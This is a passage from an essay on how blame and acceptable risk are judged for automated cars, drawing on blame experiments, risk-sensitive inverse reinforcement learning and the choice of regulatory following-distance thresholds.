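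Two crashes are too few to show which approach matches human judgement. Researchers could reconstruct many more and ask a panel of investigators or jurors who was mainly at fault in each. If a formula agreed with the majority 80% of the time, 20 crashes would give researchers about an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. They should also measure how often the panellists agree with one another, because a formula has no majority verdict to match when people are evenly split.

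### Blaming people and machines for the same act

Experiments suggest that people judge mistakes by human and machine drivers differently. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for fatal accidents in cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that legislators set the standards instead.

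Other studies suggest the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both but blamed the automated cars more. *Machines versus humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) found that people considered a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car, even if another party had caused it.

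The results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Awad and colleagues asked participants to divide blame between a person and a machine in the same car, where the person may seem to have had the final duty to intervene. In the other two studies, a machine had replaced the driver. People may also expect more of a machine whose makers advertise it as safer than a human. All three studies used descriptions of hypothetical crashes, so real juries, who hear evidence and deliberate, could respond differently.

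These findings are a problem for anyone who wants a formula to match human blame. RSS and the learned shares depend only on how the cars moved, so they treat a human and a machine alike. If people don't, either the formula leaves out something relevant or people are biased. More surveys of the same kind can't decide between these explanations, but an experiment that varied the possible reasons for the difference could help. If participants treated the two drivers alike after learning that both could see equally well and react equally fast, the original difference probably reflected assumptions about ability. If the difference remained, prejudice against machines would be more likely.

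### Inferring attitudes to risk from choices

Majumdar and Pavone did not specify how cautious a robot should be, but suggested that it might learn this from people. The basic method is to observe what someone chooses and infer the attitude to risk that would make that choice best.

Suppose a driver can take a short cut over a railway crossing, which has a 10% chance of being closed and costing 10 minutes. The alternative is a longer road without a crossing. If the driver judges delays by their CVaR over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, then for any ε of at least 10% the short cut has a risk of

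0.1 · 10/ε = 1/ε minutes.

A driver who takes the longer road when it adds 3 minutes must have an ε below 33%. If the same driver takes the short cut when the longer road adds 5 minutes, ε must be between 20% and 33%, and each further choice narrows the range.

The same choices could also come from a driver who cares only about averages but hates waiting, so that 10 minutes at the barrier feel like 40. The short cut then feels like a 4-minute delay on average, which also lies between 3 and 5. An observer can tell the two explanations apart by changing the probabilities. If the crossing is closed half the time and the longer road adds 12 minutes, the cautious driver takes the short cut because its worst delay is 10 minutes, but the driver who hates waiting avoids it because its average delay feels like 20.

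Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) developed a general version of this method in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. They assumed only that people use some coherent risk measure, not CVaR in particular. Each measure corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and each observed choice rules out some of these sets. They tried the method on ten people playing a simulated driving game. The participants ranged from nearly indifferent to risk to very cautious, and the method predicted their driving better than a model that assumed everyone minimises average cost. The advantage was largest where a collision was possible.

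This is good evidence that the method can describe how someone plays a game, but weaker evidence about how cautious a car should be, because people in a simulator face no risk of injury and ten people are too few to represent the public.

On a real road, the observer doesn't know what drivers believe either. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s keeps a 10 m gap, and an emergency stop by the car in front would cause an impact at 9.4 m/s. If the driver tolerates a CVaR of at most 3 m/s and believes that 1% of braking events are emergency stops, the gap implies an ε of at least 3.1%. If the driver believes the figure is 0.2%, an ε of 0.6% is enough. The short gap may therefore reflect a willingness to take risks or a mistake about how often emergency stops happen.

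Such mistakes are likely. In *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn probabilities by sampling choose as if they give rare events too little weight, while people who read the same probabilities in a description tend to give them too much. So a survey and a driving record could yield different values of ε for the same person.

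To validate an inferred risk attitude, researchers would need to fit it to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the others, including choices with different stakes and known probabilities. They could reasonably treat it as stable if one value of ε predicted the person's choices of route, gap and speed. If each task needed its own value, engineers would have no single human risk attitude to copy.

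### Who chooses the numbers

Someone has to choose the response times, tail fractions and thresholds, and the effects of these choices can be hard to foresee. Replacing the half-second delay in the two-car scene with the first UN model's 1.15 s lengthens the worst-case gap from 35 m to 48 m. If a designer uses the longer time to plan the car's own distance, the car becomes more cautious. In the UN benchmark, however, the longer time means more crashes count as unpreventable, which makes the test more lenient. A manufacturer could truthfully call 1.15 s a conservative assumption in the first case and a realistic one in the second.

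Tail fractions are even harder to interpret. Few members of the public could say whether they prefer an ε of 1% or 5%, though in the two-car scene the choice can determine whether a 10 m gap is allowed. People could give a useful answer if a regulator described the gaps, crashes and delays that would result from each value.

Manufacturers know most about their cars, but they gain from lenient thresholds. Engineers on standards committees have the expertise to choose thresholds, but pedestrians seldom sit on those committees. Regulators have the best claim to set thresholds that put other people at risk, because the public can hold them to account. They should publish their reasons, but they have not always done so. Olleja and colleagues note that Regulation No. 157 gives the first model's parameters without sources or justification, although the Japanese carmakers' association explains some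 of them elsewhere.

A regulator can also set a distance directly. The original regulation, as reproduced by Lexploria, required a gap of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. With the braking rates and delay of the two-car scene, the worst-case barrier function gives 25.7 m at that speed. Anyone can check a distance rule by measuring the gap, without first agreeing on a model of the careful driver.

Fitting the numbers in a formula to human behaviour can copy human faults. If most drivers in the data follow at 10 m, a fitted model will treat 10 m as normal, even if some of them were tired or late for work. Leaving out the bad drivers requires a rule for recognising them, and whoever writes that rule has to judge how people ought to drive.

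Drivers sometimes depart from the rules for good reason. They creep forward at a busy junction to show others that they intend to go, and a car that never does so may wait for minutes. Data on human behaviour are essential for predicting how people will respond to a car, but much less suitable for deciding how large a risk the car may impose on people, so the minimum gap should come from a published limit.

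Data can still help set that limit. Researchers could run the same fleet with gaps of 25 m and 35 m on comparable roads and count hard braking, cut-ins and delays. If the longer gap caused more hard braking because more drivers cut in, there would be no good case for it.
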